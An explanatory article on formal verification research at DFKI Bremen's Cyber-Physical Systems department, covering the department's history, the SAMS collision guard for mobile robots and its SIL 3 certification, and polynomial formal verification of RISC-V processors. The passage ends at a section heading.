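# DFKI Bremen's research on formal methods and cyber-physical systems

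## The Bremen department and what it means to prove a system correct

The Cyber-Physical Systems department of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) in Bremen develops methods for showing that hardware, software and robots meet their specifications, where possible by mathematical proof. In a cyber-physical system, such as a car or a robot, software and electronics sense and act on the physical world. Rolf Drechsler, a computer scientist who works on the design and testing of digital circuits, heads the department. Its two vice directors are Christoph Lüth and Dieter Hutter. Lüth studies how to construct correct software reliably, and Hutter works on security, formal methods and change management, according to their DFKI profile pages, *Prof. Dr. Christoph Lüth* and *Dr. Dieter Hutter*.

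The department's home page, DFKI's *Cyber-Physical Systems*, divides the research into three areas. The first, tools and methods for system design, covers hardware and the software closest to it. Much of this work uses RISC-V, an open, royalty-free definition of the instructions a processor must carry out. The researchers test designs, run programs on symbols that stand for unknown inputs, and prove properties of the systems. The second area, formal models, combines proof software with ontologies, which are structured descriptions of a field's concepts and how they relate. The third, smart environments, centres on the Bremen Ambient Assisted Living Lab, a 60-square-metre research flat where, according to DFKI's *Newsletter* (2012), staff try out technology to support people in old age.

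Proof is only part of what the department does. DFKI's publication list, *Publikationen*, includes 2026 work on a smart wheelchair, the resilience of seaports and duelling behaviour for football-playing robots. B-Human, a robot football team that the department's researchers run with the University of Bremen, won a world championship the same year, according to DFKI's *News*.

### One department, two names

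The department is older than its present name. According to WFB Bremen's *Artificial intelligence made in Bremen*, the idea of a Bremen laboratory grew out of contacts that Bernd Krieg-Brückner, a computer scientist at the University of Bremen, had at DFKI. The laboratory opened in February 2006 for "robotics and secure cognitive systems". It was at first an institute affiliated with the university, and PresseBox reported at the opening that the state of Bremen alone would provide its basic funding for two years. In 2009 it became DFKI's third full site, according to a release on the science news service idw. The robotics half is now a separate department, the Robotics Innovation Center. Krieg-Brückner directed the other half, then called Safe and Secure Cognitive Systems.

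In German that name was *Sichere Kognitive Systeme*, where *sicher* means both "safe" and "secure". Lüth (2025) distinguishes the two in *Systems of High Safety and Security*, a master's course at the University of Bremen. A product is safe if the risk of harm from using it stays acceptable, and secure if it withstands attack.

Cyber-Physical Systems is the later name of this department. Werner writes on the group's university web page, *Bernd Krieg-Brückner's Group*, that the group founded Cyber-Physical Systems, "formerly Safe and Secure Cognitive Systems". DFKI's newsletter called it a "new research department" in 2012 when announcing that Drechsler would head it, but the same article credits it with a recently completed project, and the issue lists Lüth among the department's staff. Lüth had already been the contact person on *Sicherungskomponente für Autonome Mobile Serviceroboter*,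 a DFKI leaflet from the Krieg-Brückner years. The leaflet gives an address in the Cartesium building, where the department still has rooms.

Drechsler took over in November 2011, according to University of Bremen's *Great Honor*, a press release about a later appointment of his. The department must have changed its name around then. DFKI's *Newsletter* (2011) still had the old name on the cover of its second issue, whose German edition has layout stamps dated 12 October 2011. The first issue of 2012, which previewed that year's CeBIT computer fair, used the new name. DFKI still uses a name similar to the old one for the Competence Center described in its *Safe & Secure Systems*. Drechsler also heads this center, but it pools experience in the field from across DFKI and is not the old department.

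Drechsler also holds a university post, which makes it harder to tell which results are DFKI's. He has been professor of computer architecture at the University of Bremen since 2001, as DFKI's *Rolf Drechsler wird ACM Fellow* notes, and his university group works on many of the same problems as his DFKI department. The two also organise conferences together, according to the University of Bremen's *Conference Management*. DFKI's publication list includes papers on circuit verification that Drechsler wrote with colleagues in Bremen and abroad, but the University of Bremen credits a long cooperation with Duke University on testing computer chips to the university group alone. A fair rule is to count a result as DFKI's if DFKI lists it or its authors give the department as their affiliation, though the university may have paid for much of the work. The distinction matters most for the proofs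 about processors, and much less for the older software work under Krieg-Brückner.

### What a proof adds to a test

DFKI's statement that formal models make it possible to "guarantee that safety-critical applications always function without errors" is too broad, because a proof's guarantee has limits. A small program is enough to show what a proof can and cannot guarantee.

Take a function that sorts a list of numbers into ascending order. A formal specification is a statement in mathematical logic of what a system must do. For sorting it needs two clauses. Call the input list *x* and the output list *y*, with entries *y*₁ to *y*ₙ:

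1. *yᵢ* ≤ *yᵢ*₊₁ for every *i* from 1 to *n* − 1.
2. Every number occurs in *y* exactly as often as it occurs in *x*.

The second clause is easy to forget. Without it, a function that returns the empty list whatever the input would satisfy the specification.

Suppose the programmer mistakenly writes the function so that it drops duplicates, and [2, 1, 2] comes out as [1, 2]. A tester runs it on a million random lists of ten 32-bit numbers. Any two entries are equal with probability 1/2³², and ten entries make 45 pairs, so roughly one random list in 95 million contains a duplicate. The million tests therefore have about a 1% chance of finding the fault. An experienced tester would try a list with duplicates by hand, but that works only for faults the tester thinks of. Testing every list is impossible, since there are 2³²⁰ lists of this length, a number with 97 digits.

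Proving a program correct means reasoning about its text instead of its runs. Insertion sort, which many people use to arrange a hand of cards, takes numbers one at a time and puts each into its place in a sorted list. A helper function, insert(*a*, *L*), puts the number *a* into the sorted list *L*. If *L* is empty, the result is [*a*]. Otherwise the function compares *a* with *b*, the first entry of *L*. If *a* ≤ *b*, then *a* goes in front of the list. If not, *b* stays in front and the function inserts *a* into the rest of *L*.

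The proof needs one lemma: if *L* is in order, then insert(*a*, *L*) is in order too, and contains exactly *a* and the entries of *L*. The argument goes by induction on the length of *L*:

- For an empty list the claim is obvious.
- If *a* ≤ *b*, then *a* is also no larger than anything that follows *b*, because *L* is in order. So *a* can stand in front.
- If *a* > *b*, the function inserts *a* into a list that is one entry shorter, where the lemma already holds. Everything in that shorter result is either *a* or an old entry of *L*, and *b* is no larger than any of them. So *b* can stand in front.

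A second induction, over the numbers still to insert, extends the result from the helper function to the whole program. The proof assumes nothing about the length of the list or the size of the numbers, so it covers every input. If the programmer had mistakenly written insert so that it drops *a* when *a* equals *b*, the second case would fail because the output would lack one copy of *a*. Nobody could then complete the proof, and the failed case would point to the faulty line.

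Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets its formal specification. A theorem prover is a program that helps to find the steps of a proof and checks each one, so it can catch a case that a tired author might skip on paper. The Bremen group used Isabelle, one of the best-known theorem provers, for SAMS, its collision guard for mobile robots. Isabelle passes every step through a small trusted core, so a mistake elsewhere in the tool should not let a false theorem through.

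For software, the usual goal is functional correctness, which means that a program runs without errors and returns the results its specification requires. The lemma covers only the results, and proving that the program runs without errors takes further arguments. The helper function always finishes, because each call works on a shorter list, but a version in the programming language C must also never read past the end of an array. Even a complete proof of that version depends on a mathematical description of C, and on a compiler and a processor that behave as described. A real program can also run out of memory, a limit that lists in mathematics don't have.

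Proving a system correct takes far more work than testing it. Lüth arranges the methods on a scale from easy to use to powerful. Testing is at the easy end, and formal verification, which covers all cases, is at the powerful end. Just before formal verification comes model checking, which proves properties automatically by reducing the problem to a finite number of states.

### The right system, or the system built right

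A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but no prover can determine whether the specification describes what people need. Lüth draws the customary engineering distinction between verification, which checks whether the developers built the system right, and validation, which checks whether they built the right system.

Suppose the lists to be sorted contain surnames, and the specification orders them by the numeric codes that computers assign to letters. The code for Ö is higher than the code for Z, so a function proved correct would put Özdemir after Zimmermann, although a German reader would look for Özdemir near O in a phone book. A better proof would not help, because the program already meets its specification. Somebody has to notice the mistake by looking at the specification or the output.

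Specifications also go wrong through assumptions that nobody writes down. Lüth's lecture traces the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996 to a number that was too large for the space reserved for it. The overflow, caused by an unnecessary data transmission, crashed the positioning system, and a second, redundant unit failed in the same way. The on-board computer then had a false position and steered to correct a deviation that did not exist. This made the rocket unstable, and it destroyed itself. The engineers had taken the positioning unit unchanged from Ariane 4, where the values stayed small enough, so nobody had recorded the limit.

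Formal verification alone would not have saved the rocket, because a valid proof for Ariane 4 would not have applied to Ariane 5. But proving that a number fits into its space requires stating how large the number may become, so the specification would have included that limit as an explicit condition. An engineer reusing the unit could then have checked whether Ariane 5 met it. Much of the practical value of a proof lies in its list of conditions, so it helps to read them first in any verification result.

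### CASL and Hets

Krieg-Brückner's group came to DFKI with long experience in writing specifications. By the mid-1990s researchers had designed many specification languages, each with its own tools, and a specification written in one was of little use to people who worked in another. An international group that included Krieg-Brückner set out to agree on a common language. The result was CASL, which Egidio Astesiano, Michel Bidoit, Hélène Kirchner and colleagues presented in *CASL: the Common Algebraic Specification Language* (2002).

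A specification in CASL declares kinds of data and the operations on them, and states axioms in first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists". For sorting, the axioms would be the two clauses above. They specify the result but not the method, so insertion sort and faster algorithms can all satisfy them. CASL allows operations that have no result for some inputs, such as taking the first entry of an empty list. It also lets users build large specifications out of small ones. For example, they can specify sorting once for any ordered kind of data and then apply it to numbers or surnames. The specification then explicitly states the choice of ordering, which is where the phone book went wrong.

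Describing how processes communicate, however, calls for a different logic from describing data, and ontologies have logics of their own. Till Mossakowski, Christian Maeder and Klaus Lüttich built a tool in Bremen for combining such logics and described it in *The Heterogeneous Tool Set, Hets* (2007). Hets represents each logic by a vocabulary, sentences, the structures those sentences can describe, and a rule for when a sentence is true of a structure. Translations connect the logics. A translation is sound if it preserves truth, so that whatever a prover derives in the target logic also holds in the original one.

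A user can write a specification in CASL and have Hets translate an unproved claim into the logic of Isabelle, where a person guides the proof, or pass it to an automatic prover such as SPASS. Hets keeps the whole project as a graph. The nodes are specifications, and the links show how they depend on each other, including claims not yet proved. If somebody changes a specification, the graph shows which proofs need to be checked again. But the user has to trust the translations as well as the provers.

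### Why learned components are difficult

A proof like the one for insertion sort needs a specification and a program whose structure the proof can follow. Both requirements are hard to meet for learned components, such as neural networks.

A programmer wrote each line of insert for a reason, and the proof follows those reasons case by case. The hand-written part of a neural network is short and consists mostly of multiplication and addition. The network's behaviour depends on the numbers that training produced, often many millions of them, and nobody chose any of them for a reason that a proof could use. One can prove that the code multiplies and adds correctly, which is useful, but the proof would hold just as well for a badly trained network.

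The missing specification is probably the deeper problem. Nobody has a formula that separates all camera images with a pedestrian from all those without, and if somebody had one, there would be little reason to train a network. Engineers instead have labelled examples, which amount to a long list of tests. Standards bodies have responded with ISO 21448, which Lüth lists as the complement, for autonomous vehicles with AI algorithms, to ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended function, since a car can work exactly as its makers intended and still be dangerous. Proof is also difficult because many cyber-physical systems can modify themselves, as DFKI pointed out in 2012, and a proof about a controller no longer applies once the controller has learned something new.

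A network can still be partially specified. A team may be able to prove that its steering command never exceeds a limit, or that a slight change in brightness does not alter its classification of a particular image. The department has since taken on learned behaviour directly in VeryHuman, a project on humanoid robots. An older approach leaves the software that chooses the robot's path unproved and puts a small, proved program between it and the wheels. How the path was chosen then matters much less, as long as the small program always stops the robot in time.

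## A collision guard for mobile robots, proved and certified

From 2006 to 2009 the Bremen department built a small program of this kind for driverless factory vehicles and service robots. The project was called SAMS, from the German for "safety component for autonomous mobile service robots". DFKI led it, and its partners were the University of Bremen and Leuze lumiflex, a manufacturer of safety laser scanners. These scanners sweep a laser beam around and measure the distance to the nearest object in each direction.

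Factories already protected vehicles with these scanners, but the safety zones were fixed in advance. A safety zone is the area that must be free of obstacles for the vehicle to stop in time. Scanners from the competitor Sick could switch between four or eight sets of zones, depending on the model, according to the project's final report, *Schlussbericht des Projektes SAMS* (Lüth, 2010). Each zone has to suit the most demanding movement it covers, so it is too large for most others. Vehicles therefore drive over-cautiously, as *The Importance of Being Formal* (Frese, Hausmann and colleagues, 2009) explains. SAMS instead computes a new zone from the vehicle's current movement.

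### From speed to safety zone

*Guaranteeing Functional Safety* (Täubig, Frese and colleagues, 2012) gives the algorithm in full. An installer first enters the vehicle's outline as a convex polygon, at least one braking distance measured in straight driving, and the delay before braking starts. While the vehicle drives, the program receives an interval that must contain the true speed *v* and another that must contain the true turning rate *ω*. It takes intervals because wheels slip and sensors are imprecise, so a zone computed from a single exact reading would never be quite right.

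Suppose a vehicle needs 1.6 m to stop from its top speed of 2 m/s, its brakes respond after 0.2 s, and the farthest point of its outline lies *D* = 0.8 m from its reference point. It is driving at 1.4 to 1.5 m/s and turning at 0.9 to 1.1 radians per second (a radian is about 57 degrees).

The program estimates the braking distance at lower speeds by drawing a straight line from zero to the measured point. At 1 m/s this gives 0.8 m. With constant deceleration the true distance would be only 0.4 m, because it grows with the square of the speed. The true curve lies below the line for all the usual kinds of brake, so the program overestimates the distance, which is safe. More measurements bring the line closer to the curve.

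A turning vehicle has extra energy to lose, so the program looks up the braking distance for a higher straight-line speed, √(*v*² + *D*²*ω*²), at which the vehicle would have at least as much energy. For *v* = 1.5 and *ω* = 1, this speed is 1.7 m/s and the braking distance is 1.36 m. Dividing the distance by the speed gives 0.8 s, and adding the delay gives 1 s. The program multiplies this time by *v* and *ω* to get the length of the braking arc, 1.5 m, and the angle through which the vehicle turns, 1 radian. For the full intervals, the arc is 1.4 to 1.5 m long and the angle is between 0.9 and 1.1 radians. The method also works for a vehicle turning on the spot, which does not move forward as it brakes.

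**The swept area.** These limits combine into four extreme movements. For each one, the program follows every corner of the outline along its arc and encloses the arc with a few points. It then takes the convex hull of all the points, which is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. Following the corners is enough because the vehicle always lies within the convex hull of its corners.

**The buffer.** A movement between the four extremes can bulge slightly out of the hull, so the program widens the hull on all sides by a buffer radius *q*. If *δ* is half the width of the angle range and *s* the longest braking arc, then

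*q* = (1/6) *δ*² *s* + (1 − cos *δ*) *D*.

The first term covers the bend in the line of possible stopping positions, and the second covers the bulge from the vehicle's rotation. In the example, the angle range is 0.2 radians wide, so *q* = (1/6)(0.1)²(1.5) + (1 − cos 0.1)(0.8). That is 2.5 mm plus 4.0 mm, or about 6.5 mm. When Täubig and colleagues assumed a 2% error in each wheel sensor, the buffer never exceeded 16 mm.

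Finally, the program divides the laser scanner's field of view into narrow sectors and stores how far the zone extends in each. If the scanner measures a distance shorter than the stored one in any sector, something is in the zone and the vehicle must stop. On a 2 GHz Intel processor, the whole computation took less than 0.3 milliseconds for outlines with fewer than ten corners.

### Proving the C code

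The team wrote the program in a restricted form of C for safety-critical software and put a formal comment above each function it wanted to prove. The comment states what must hold when the function is called, what will hold when it finishes, and which memory it may change. For the function that computes the safety zone for a single braking arc, the main condition is that the path of every point of the robot along its arc lies inside the zone. The robot has infinitely many points, but in Isabelle the team could still write this condition almost as it would appear in a geometry textbook.

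Keeping specifications this far from the code makes the proofs harder, but Frese and colleagues give a good reason for it, using the example of a function that decides whether a point lies inside a convex polygon. The usual code goes around the polygon and checks that the point is to the left of every edge. Defining "inside" the same way in the specification would make the proof easy, but a programmer who misunderstood the geometry would make the same mistake in both places. The team instead defined the inside as the outline and everything it encloses, and set out to prove that the two definitions agree. While formalising the argument, they noticed a missing condition: the code treats a polygon with only two corners as an infinite line, which is dangerous if the polygon represents free space.

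To prove a function correct, the team's tool translates the C text and its comment into Isabelle's language. Automatic procedures then work backwards from the condition that must hold at the end. If the last statement is *q* = *a* + *b* and the condition is *q* ≥ *a*, then *b* ≥ 0 must hold just before it. The condition they reach at the top of the function must follow from its starting condition. The procedures handle routine matters such as memory access, and a person proves the geometry. The team proved each function separately, assuming that the functions it calls meet their specifications.

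The proofs also needed a geometry library. Walter, Täubig and Lüth report in *Experiences in Applying Formal Verification in Robotics* that it contained about 110 definitions and 510 lemmas and theorems. A researcher with a good background in mathematics, but new to Isabelle, wrote it in about five months.

### What the team proved, and what it tested

The program has 39 functions, of which the team proved 29 in Isabelle. Täubig and colleagues set out where the other evidence comes from:

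| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Braking formula, derived from physics | Proof on paper, parts of it also in Isabelle |
| C code for the braking formula | Proof in Isabelle |
| Safety zone for a single braking arc | Proof in Isabelle |
| Extension to intervals, with the buffer radius | Most functions in Isabelle, the rest on paper |
| Conversion to a laser scan | Proof on paper, and tests |
| Main function, which calls all the steps | Proof on paper, and tests |
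| Rounding and overflow | Tests |

The project was running short of time, so the conversion and the main function were tested instead of formally proved, with the certifier's agreement. As a result, no single Isabelle theorem covers the whole computation from the sensor intervals to the finished scan. The earlier paper by Walter and colleagues gives the impression that Isabelle had confirmed both the braking computation and the zone, but the 2012 account is more precise and more reliable. According to Lüth's final report, the certified software never included the step that compares the zone with the scanner's readings.

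Work on the proofs exposed a mistake in how the team estimated braking distance. At first the specification demanded an emergency stop whenever the vehicle exceeded the highest speed with a measured braking distance. Vehicles often slightly exceed that speed, and constant emergency stops would have made the guard useless. The team therefore decided to estimate the braking distance at higher speeds, and initially let it grow with the square of the speed. This is correct for constant deceleration, but the team had assumed only that the brakes absorb energy at least as fast at high speed as at low speed. A brake that always absorbs energy at the same rate meets this assumption, and its braking distance grows with the cube of the speed.

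Walter and colleagues report that the proof succeeded only with the cubic formula. The final version allows speeds up to 20% above the measured maximum, which is 2.4 m/s for the example vehicle. At that speed, the old quadratic formula gives a braking distance of 2.30 m and the cubic formula gives 2.76 m, so the old formula could have left the zone 46 cm too short.

The final report's change log dates the correction to 6 August 2009, seven weeks after the team presented its work to the certifier for acceptance. One of the certifier's reviewers had released an earlier version of the same document that February, so the wrong formula had probably passed human review before the attempted proof exposed the error.

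### The certificate and the cost

TÜV Süd Rail, part of a German inspection company, carried out the certification under IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, because mobile robots had no standard of their own. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by how reliably they must work, from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4. Driverless vehicles typically need SIL 2 for collision avoidance. SIL 3 is the highest level for workplace safety, and SIL 4 is mostly used on railways.

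TÜV Süd confirmed in a letter that the team had developed the software according to the standard at SIL 3, and that it had no safety objections to the software's use for computing safety zones. A second letter approved the verification tool for other programs written in the same form of C. C. Walter and colleagues were surprised at how open the reviewers were to a theorem prover. The team had argued for Isabelle partly on its record, which they estimated at two million hours of serious use.

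The certificate did not cover system integration, such as building a robot around the software. The team and TÜV Süd had agreed early on to leave out the hardware, since any change to it for mass production would have required a new certificate. According to the user manual in Lüth's report, the module is not itself a certified product, and whoever builds it into a vehicle is responsible for meeting the standards. A manufacturer therefore can't claim SIL 3 for a robot just because it contains SAMS.

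Täubig and colleagues put the effort at roughly 30 person-months, including preparing and reviewing all the documents but not developing the verification tool. For comparison, they gave experienced project managers in industry a three-page description of the software and asked how much effort it would take to develop and certify it in their usual way. Two replied, with estimates of 12 and 87 person-months, a range wide enough to make almost any figure look reasonable. Täubig and colleagues conclude that proof takes about as much effort as conventional methods, but admit that two answers have no statistical value.

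Proof saved work because the verified functions needed no functional tests, but it made later changes more laborious. Rearranging a few statements could break a proof even when the program still did the same thing, and somebody then had to repair it by hand. In 2009 Frese and colleagues judged that formalisation on this scale was not yet viable for industry.

If the guard is too cautious, its zone becomes so large that the robot can no longer get through a door. In simulated straight driving, the area of the zone was 39% too large with one braking measurement, 12% with two and 1% with nine. Täubig and colleagues recommend taking two measurements. In curves the excess was larger, 62% with one measurement and 27% with nine, because the convex hull also covers the inside of the bend.

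### How well the assumptions hold

SAMS guarantees only that the vehicle will not hit stationary obstacles. Täubig and colleagues say this limitation is normal in industry, where engineers assume that nobody deliberately steps in front of a moving vehicle. If somebody did, the guard would at least reduce the speed of the impact. They could extend the algorithm to moving obstacles, but would first need a safety standard that sets a maximum speed for those obstacles.

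The zones would also become much larger. With constant deceleration, the vehicle in the example takes 1.8 s to stop from 2 m/s, including the delay, and a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 2.5 m in that time. The authors' reply is reasonable for a factory with trained staff but much weaker for a home with small children, and household robots are the first application their paper mentions.

The braking formula assumes that the vehicle keeps its steering angle while it brakes, but a skidding vehicle would leave the arc. The authors argue that wider input intervals make the zone large enough to include such deviations, but their simulation can't confirm this because it assumes the same circular path. They also concede that one step is not strictly on the safe side, because it treats the braking force as acting at a single point instead of at several wheels. The simulation offers some reassurance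 about this step, because even in a sharp curve the computed braking distance was 11% longer than the simulated one. Industry commonly ignored the turning rate.

The intervals must contain the true speed and turning rate. If a wheel slips more than the installer allowed for, the zone can be too small even though every theorem is still true. Täubig and colleagues leave the choice of margin to the certification of the complete vehicle. That is the right place for it, but whether the proof applies then depends on a number set outside it.

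Isabelle's proofs also treat the program's numbers as exact and unlimited in size, while a real processor rounds them and can overflow. The team tested for both problems by comparing the program's results with those of a more precise version, and added 1 mm to the buffer for every metre of the zone's extent to cover rounding. Such tests are accepted practice, but Walter and colleagues admit that a run-time error could still go undetected in exceptional cases. This gap deserves attention because an overflow destroyed the first Ariane 5.

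### Checking results that nobody can prove

The SAMS proofs were possible because geometry can express everything the program has to do. Face detection, like pedestrian detection, lacks a formal specification, and Täubig and colleagues see no prospect of a similar proof for it. They recommend testing the detector as a whole and proving at most parts of it, such as an image filter. Algorithms that rely on random numbers are difficult for another reason. IEC 61508 accepts a small probability of failure, but a certificate needs a figure for a program that runs for a finite time. Täubig and colleagues knew only of theorems in which the probability approaches zero with unlimited computing effort.

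Many robot programs are optimisers, which search for the best solution by some numerical measure but often find one that is only better than its neighbours. Proving anything useful about the outcome of such a search is hard, but checking a solution once it exists is usually much easier. The researchers therefore propose leaving the optimiser unverified and verifying only a small checker, which switches the robot to a safe mode if the solution is not good enough. For a route planner, the checker could compare each stretch of the proposed route with a map of known obstacles. This would work just as well if a neural network had proposed the route.

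A checker still needs a specification of what counts as good enough, so this approach doesn't work for the face detector. The approach also requires a safe mode that the machine can reach in time, such as stopping, which is possible for a factory vehicle but not for an aircraft in flight.

Safe-ROS, a robot guard that Diana Benjumea, Marie Farrell and Louise Dennis presented in 2025, has a similar division of labour. One system controls the robot's normal work, and an independent safety system can stop it. They demonstrated it on a robot that inspects nuclear facilities, with a small software agent as the safety system. The agent halts the robot when it detects that an obstacle is too close. The researchers verified that the agent meets this requirement, and tested the whole robot in simulation and in the laboratory. Their proof covers the decision to stop, which SAMS left to whoever installs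 it. The SAMS proofs cover how much room a vehicle needs at its current speed and turning rate, and therefore which obstacles should count as too close.

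## Proving processors correct at a predictable cost

The SAMS proofs assume that the processor carries out every instruction as its manual describes. Chip makers need to check this before production, because a software update usually can't repair a faulty circuit.

Proofs about circuits need much less human guidance than the SAMS proofs did. An engineer gives a tool the circuit and a description of what it should compute, and the tool searches for the proof automatically. Such tools often handle circuits with several million gates, as Drechsler (2020) notes in *PolyAdd*, but on other circuits they run out of time or memory, and users can hardly tell in advance which will happen. Mahzoon and Drechsler (2024) warn in *Polynomial Formal Verification of Arithmetic Circuits* that this unpredictability can disrupt the whole schedule for making a chip.

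Drechsler's response is polynomial formal verification (PFV), in which the researcher proves both that the circuit is correct and that the time and memory needed for that proof grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the design. If the time grows with the square of the number of bits, doubling the bits quadruples the time, whereas with exponential growth a single extra bit can double it. An engineer who knows the bound can estimate how much time and memory a method will need, and choose between methods before running them.

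Most of this work belongs to PolyVer, a project of Drechsler's university group. The German Research Foundation funds it, according to the University of Bremen's *PolyVer*. Author affiliations on the papers show DFKI's involvement. Drechsler usually lists both the university and DFKI, Abhoy Kole of DFKI co-wrote the 2024 processor paper, and Luca Müller, first author of the 2026 paper on arithmetic units, lists only DFKI.

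### A decision diagram for a two-bit adder

A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents a yes-or-no function as a graph. Each node tests one input and has two arrows, one for 0 and one for 1, and every path ends at an answer. The inputs come in the same order on every path. Merging identical nodes and removing nodes whose two arrows lead to the same place produces a reduced diagram. Each function has only one reduced diagram for a fixed order of inputs, so two circuits compute the same function exactly when their reduced diagrams are identical.

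Take an adder for two-bit numbers, *a*₁*a*₀ and *b*₁*b*₀. It has three outputs, each with its own diagram: two sum bits and a carry, which is 1 when the total is 4 or more. With the inputs in the order *a*₀, *b*₀, *a*₁, *b*₁, the diagram for the carry has five nodes:

| Node | Input | If 0 | If 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a*₀ | node 3 | node 2 |
| 2 | *b*₀ | node 3 | node 4 |
| 3 | *a*₁ | answer 0 | node 5 |
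| 4 | *a*₁ | node 5 | answer 1 |
| 5 | *b*₁ | answer 0 | answer 1 |

For 3 + 1, or 11 + 01 in binary, the path starts at node 1. Both low bits are 1, so it goes through node 2 to node 4. There, *a*₁ is 1, so the answer is 1, which is right because the total is 4.

This order follows addition by hand, column by column from the right. Only the carry from each column affects the columns after it, so each further column adds just three nodes. A 32-bit adder needs 95 nodes for its final carry.

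If all the bits of *a* come before those of *b*, the diagram must distinguish every value of *a* until it reaches the bits of *b*. For two-bit numbers this adds only one node, making six instead of five. For *n*-bit numbers the diagram needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 nodes, or about 8.6 billion for a 32-bit adder.

No variable order keeps BDDs small for multiplication, because every bit of one number is multiplied by every bit of the other, and no order can place all these pairs close together. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that the BDDs for a multiplier's outputs grow exponentially, a result that Drechsler and Mahzoon (2023) cite in *Divide and Verify*. For multipliers, they propose symbolic computer algebra, which describes gates by polynomials. This method has been used to verify simply built multipliers with a million gates, but the polynomials grow too large for some fast adders. Drechsler and Mahzoon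 therefore suggest using BDDs for addition and logic operations, and algebra for multiplication, although their short paper gives no run times for the combination.

### Bounding every step

A proof can be slow even when the final diagram is small, because the tool builds diagrams gate by gate, starting from the inputs, and an intermediate diagram might be enormous. This construction is called symbolic simulation because the tool runs the circuit on variables instead of particular numbers.

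Researchers already knew that the outputs of an adder have small diagrams. In *PolyAdd*, Drechsler proved that the intermediate diagrams stay small too. With the inputs interleaved as above and the columns numbered from 0, the diagram for sum bit *i* has at most 3*i* + 7 nodes, and the one for carry bit *i* has at most 3*i* + 6. The last carry of a 32-bit adder therefore needs at most 99 nodes. This is four more than the 95 because it includes the two answers and two nodes for a carry that enters from outside.

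Combining diagrams at a gate takes time at most proportional to the product of their sizes. If the number of gates and the sizes of all the diagrams stay polynomial, so does the time for the whole construction. Drechsler showed this for three adder designs. The ripple-carry adder passes a carry from column to column, which is simple but slow. The conditional-sum adder calculates the upper half twice, once for each possible carry, then picks the right result. The carry look-ahead adder works out which blocks of columns would produce a carry or pass one on.

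*PolyAdd* does not determine the exponent of the polynomial bound. Weingarten, Mahzoon and colleagues (2023) worked it out for the ripple-carry adder in *Polynomial Formal Verification of a Processor*. If the diagram for the incoming carry has *C* nodes, one column takes at most 41*C* + 72 steps. Since *C* grows in proportion to the column's position, the total for an *n*-bit adder is O(*n*²), meaning that for large *n* it stays below some constant times *n*². Their formula gives about 64,500 steps for 32 bits and 255,000 for 64.

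### One instruction at a time

A processor computes many functions, and the instruction determines which. Weingarten and colleagues first tried to build diagrams for an entire single-cycle RISC-V processor, which completes every instruction in one tick of its clock. A version with 22-bit instructions already needed more than 150 million nodes, and larger ones exhausted 32 gigabytes of memory. They then took the instructions one by one:

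1. Isolate the hardware. The researchers cut away the registers and the memory and treat the values stored there as inputs. They fix the bits that identify an instruction, such as ADD, leave the numbers to be added unknown, and delete every gate that has become constant or irrelevant.
2. Build a reference diagram of what the instruction should do. For ADD, it comes from a ripple-carry adder.
3. Simulate the isolated hardware symbolically to get its diagram.
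4. Compare the two diagrams.

The design was a 32-bit processor with the base instruction set RV32I. The paper's advertised run time of less than one second covers only the work on the diagrams, which took 27 milliseconds for 29 instructions. Isolating the hardware took about 16 minutes, four fifths of it for four shift instructions. The researchers derived their bound of O(*n*²) only for the symbolic simulation, which was already fast.

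Most real processors spread an instruction over several clock ticks. In *PolyMiR* (2023), Weingarten, Datta and Drechsler moved on to such a design, MicroRV32, an open-source processor for teaching and research. They assumed that the connections between its stages were free of faults. Weingarten, Datta and colleagues then covered all the processor's units in *Complete and Efficient Verification for a RISC-V Processor using Formal Verification* (2024). The control unit, which steers the others, moves through a fixed set of states. For each state, they compared the unit's signals with a list taken from the specification. In the table, *k* is the number of instructions and *m* the number of states.

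| Unit | Bound | Isolating the hardware | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | O(*n*) | 4.7 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Decode and extension | O(*n*²) | 35.4 ms | 3.5 ms |
| Execute | O(*n*²) | 182.2 ms | 15.0 ms |
| Control | O(*km*) | 56.0 ms | 2.6 ms |

The proofs take about 0.3 seconds in total, now that better data structures and a general model of shifting have removed the 16-minute bottleneck. They leave out multiplication and division, which belong to an extension of RISC-V, and the method handles only circuits whose behaviour lasts a few clock ticks. "Complete" means that the researchers checked every unit, one after another. As with SAMS, no single theorem covers the whole system, so there is no proof that the connected units execute any program correctly.

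Weingarten, Datta and Drechsler (2025) followed this with a journal paper, *Polynomial Formal Verification of a RISC-V Processor*. PolyVer's publication list for 2025 includes a chapter on RISC-V processors with customised multipliers, which addresses one of the omissions.

### Operands of up to 128 bits

In *Scalability Matters* (2026), Müller, Nadeem and Drechsler verified MicroRV32's arithmetic logic unit, the part that calculates, at 32, 64 and 128 bits to see how verification time grows with bit width. They made the 64- and 128-bit versions by extending the 32-bit design. RISC-V's 128-bit instruction set is still a draft.

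This time they used a SAT solver, a program that searches for inputs that make a logical formula true. They fed the same inputs to the unit and to a reference circuit, and had the solver search for values that make at least one output differ. If there are none, the two circuits agree. To avoid checking every combination at once, they cut the joined circuit into pieces, one per output bit for additions, and passed the possible values at each cut to the next piece. With *n* pieces of at most *w* inputs each, the work is at most proportional to *n* · 2ʷ.

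Checking all 37 instructions took about 10 minutes at 32 bits, 21 minutes at 64 and 61 minutes at 128. The researchers also planted a fault in one instruction from each of four groups, at all three widths, by inverting a wire. The tool found all twelve faults. For 64-bit addition, it took 0.2 seconds to find the fault and 5.3 seconds to prove the correct version.

Müller and colleagues give O(*n*²) as the bound for the whole unit, but their own figures for addition don't support this. *w* was 12, 14 and 16, rising by two each time the width doubled, so *n* · 2ʷ equals 4*n*³ at all three widths, which is cubic growth. The run time for the arithmetic instructions rose 5.6-fold from 64 to 128 bits, where quadratic growth would give a factor of four. A cubic bound is still polynomial, as the main claim requires, but the researchers inferred the pattern in *w* from three widths and did not prove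 it for every *n*. The three proofs of correctness don't depend on the pattern.

### What a polynomial bound leaves open

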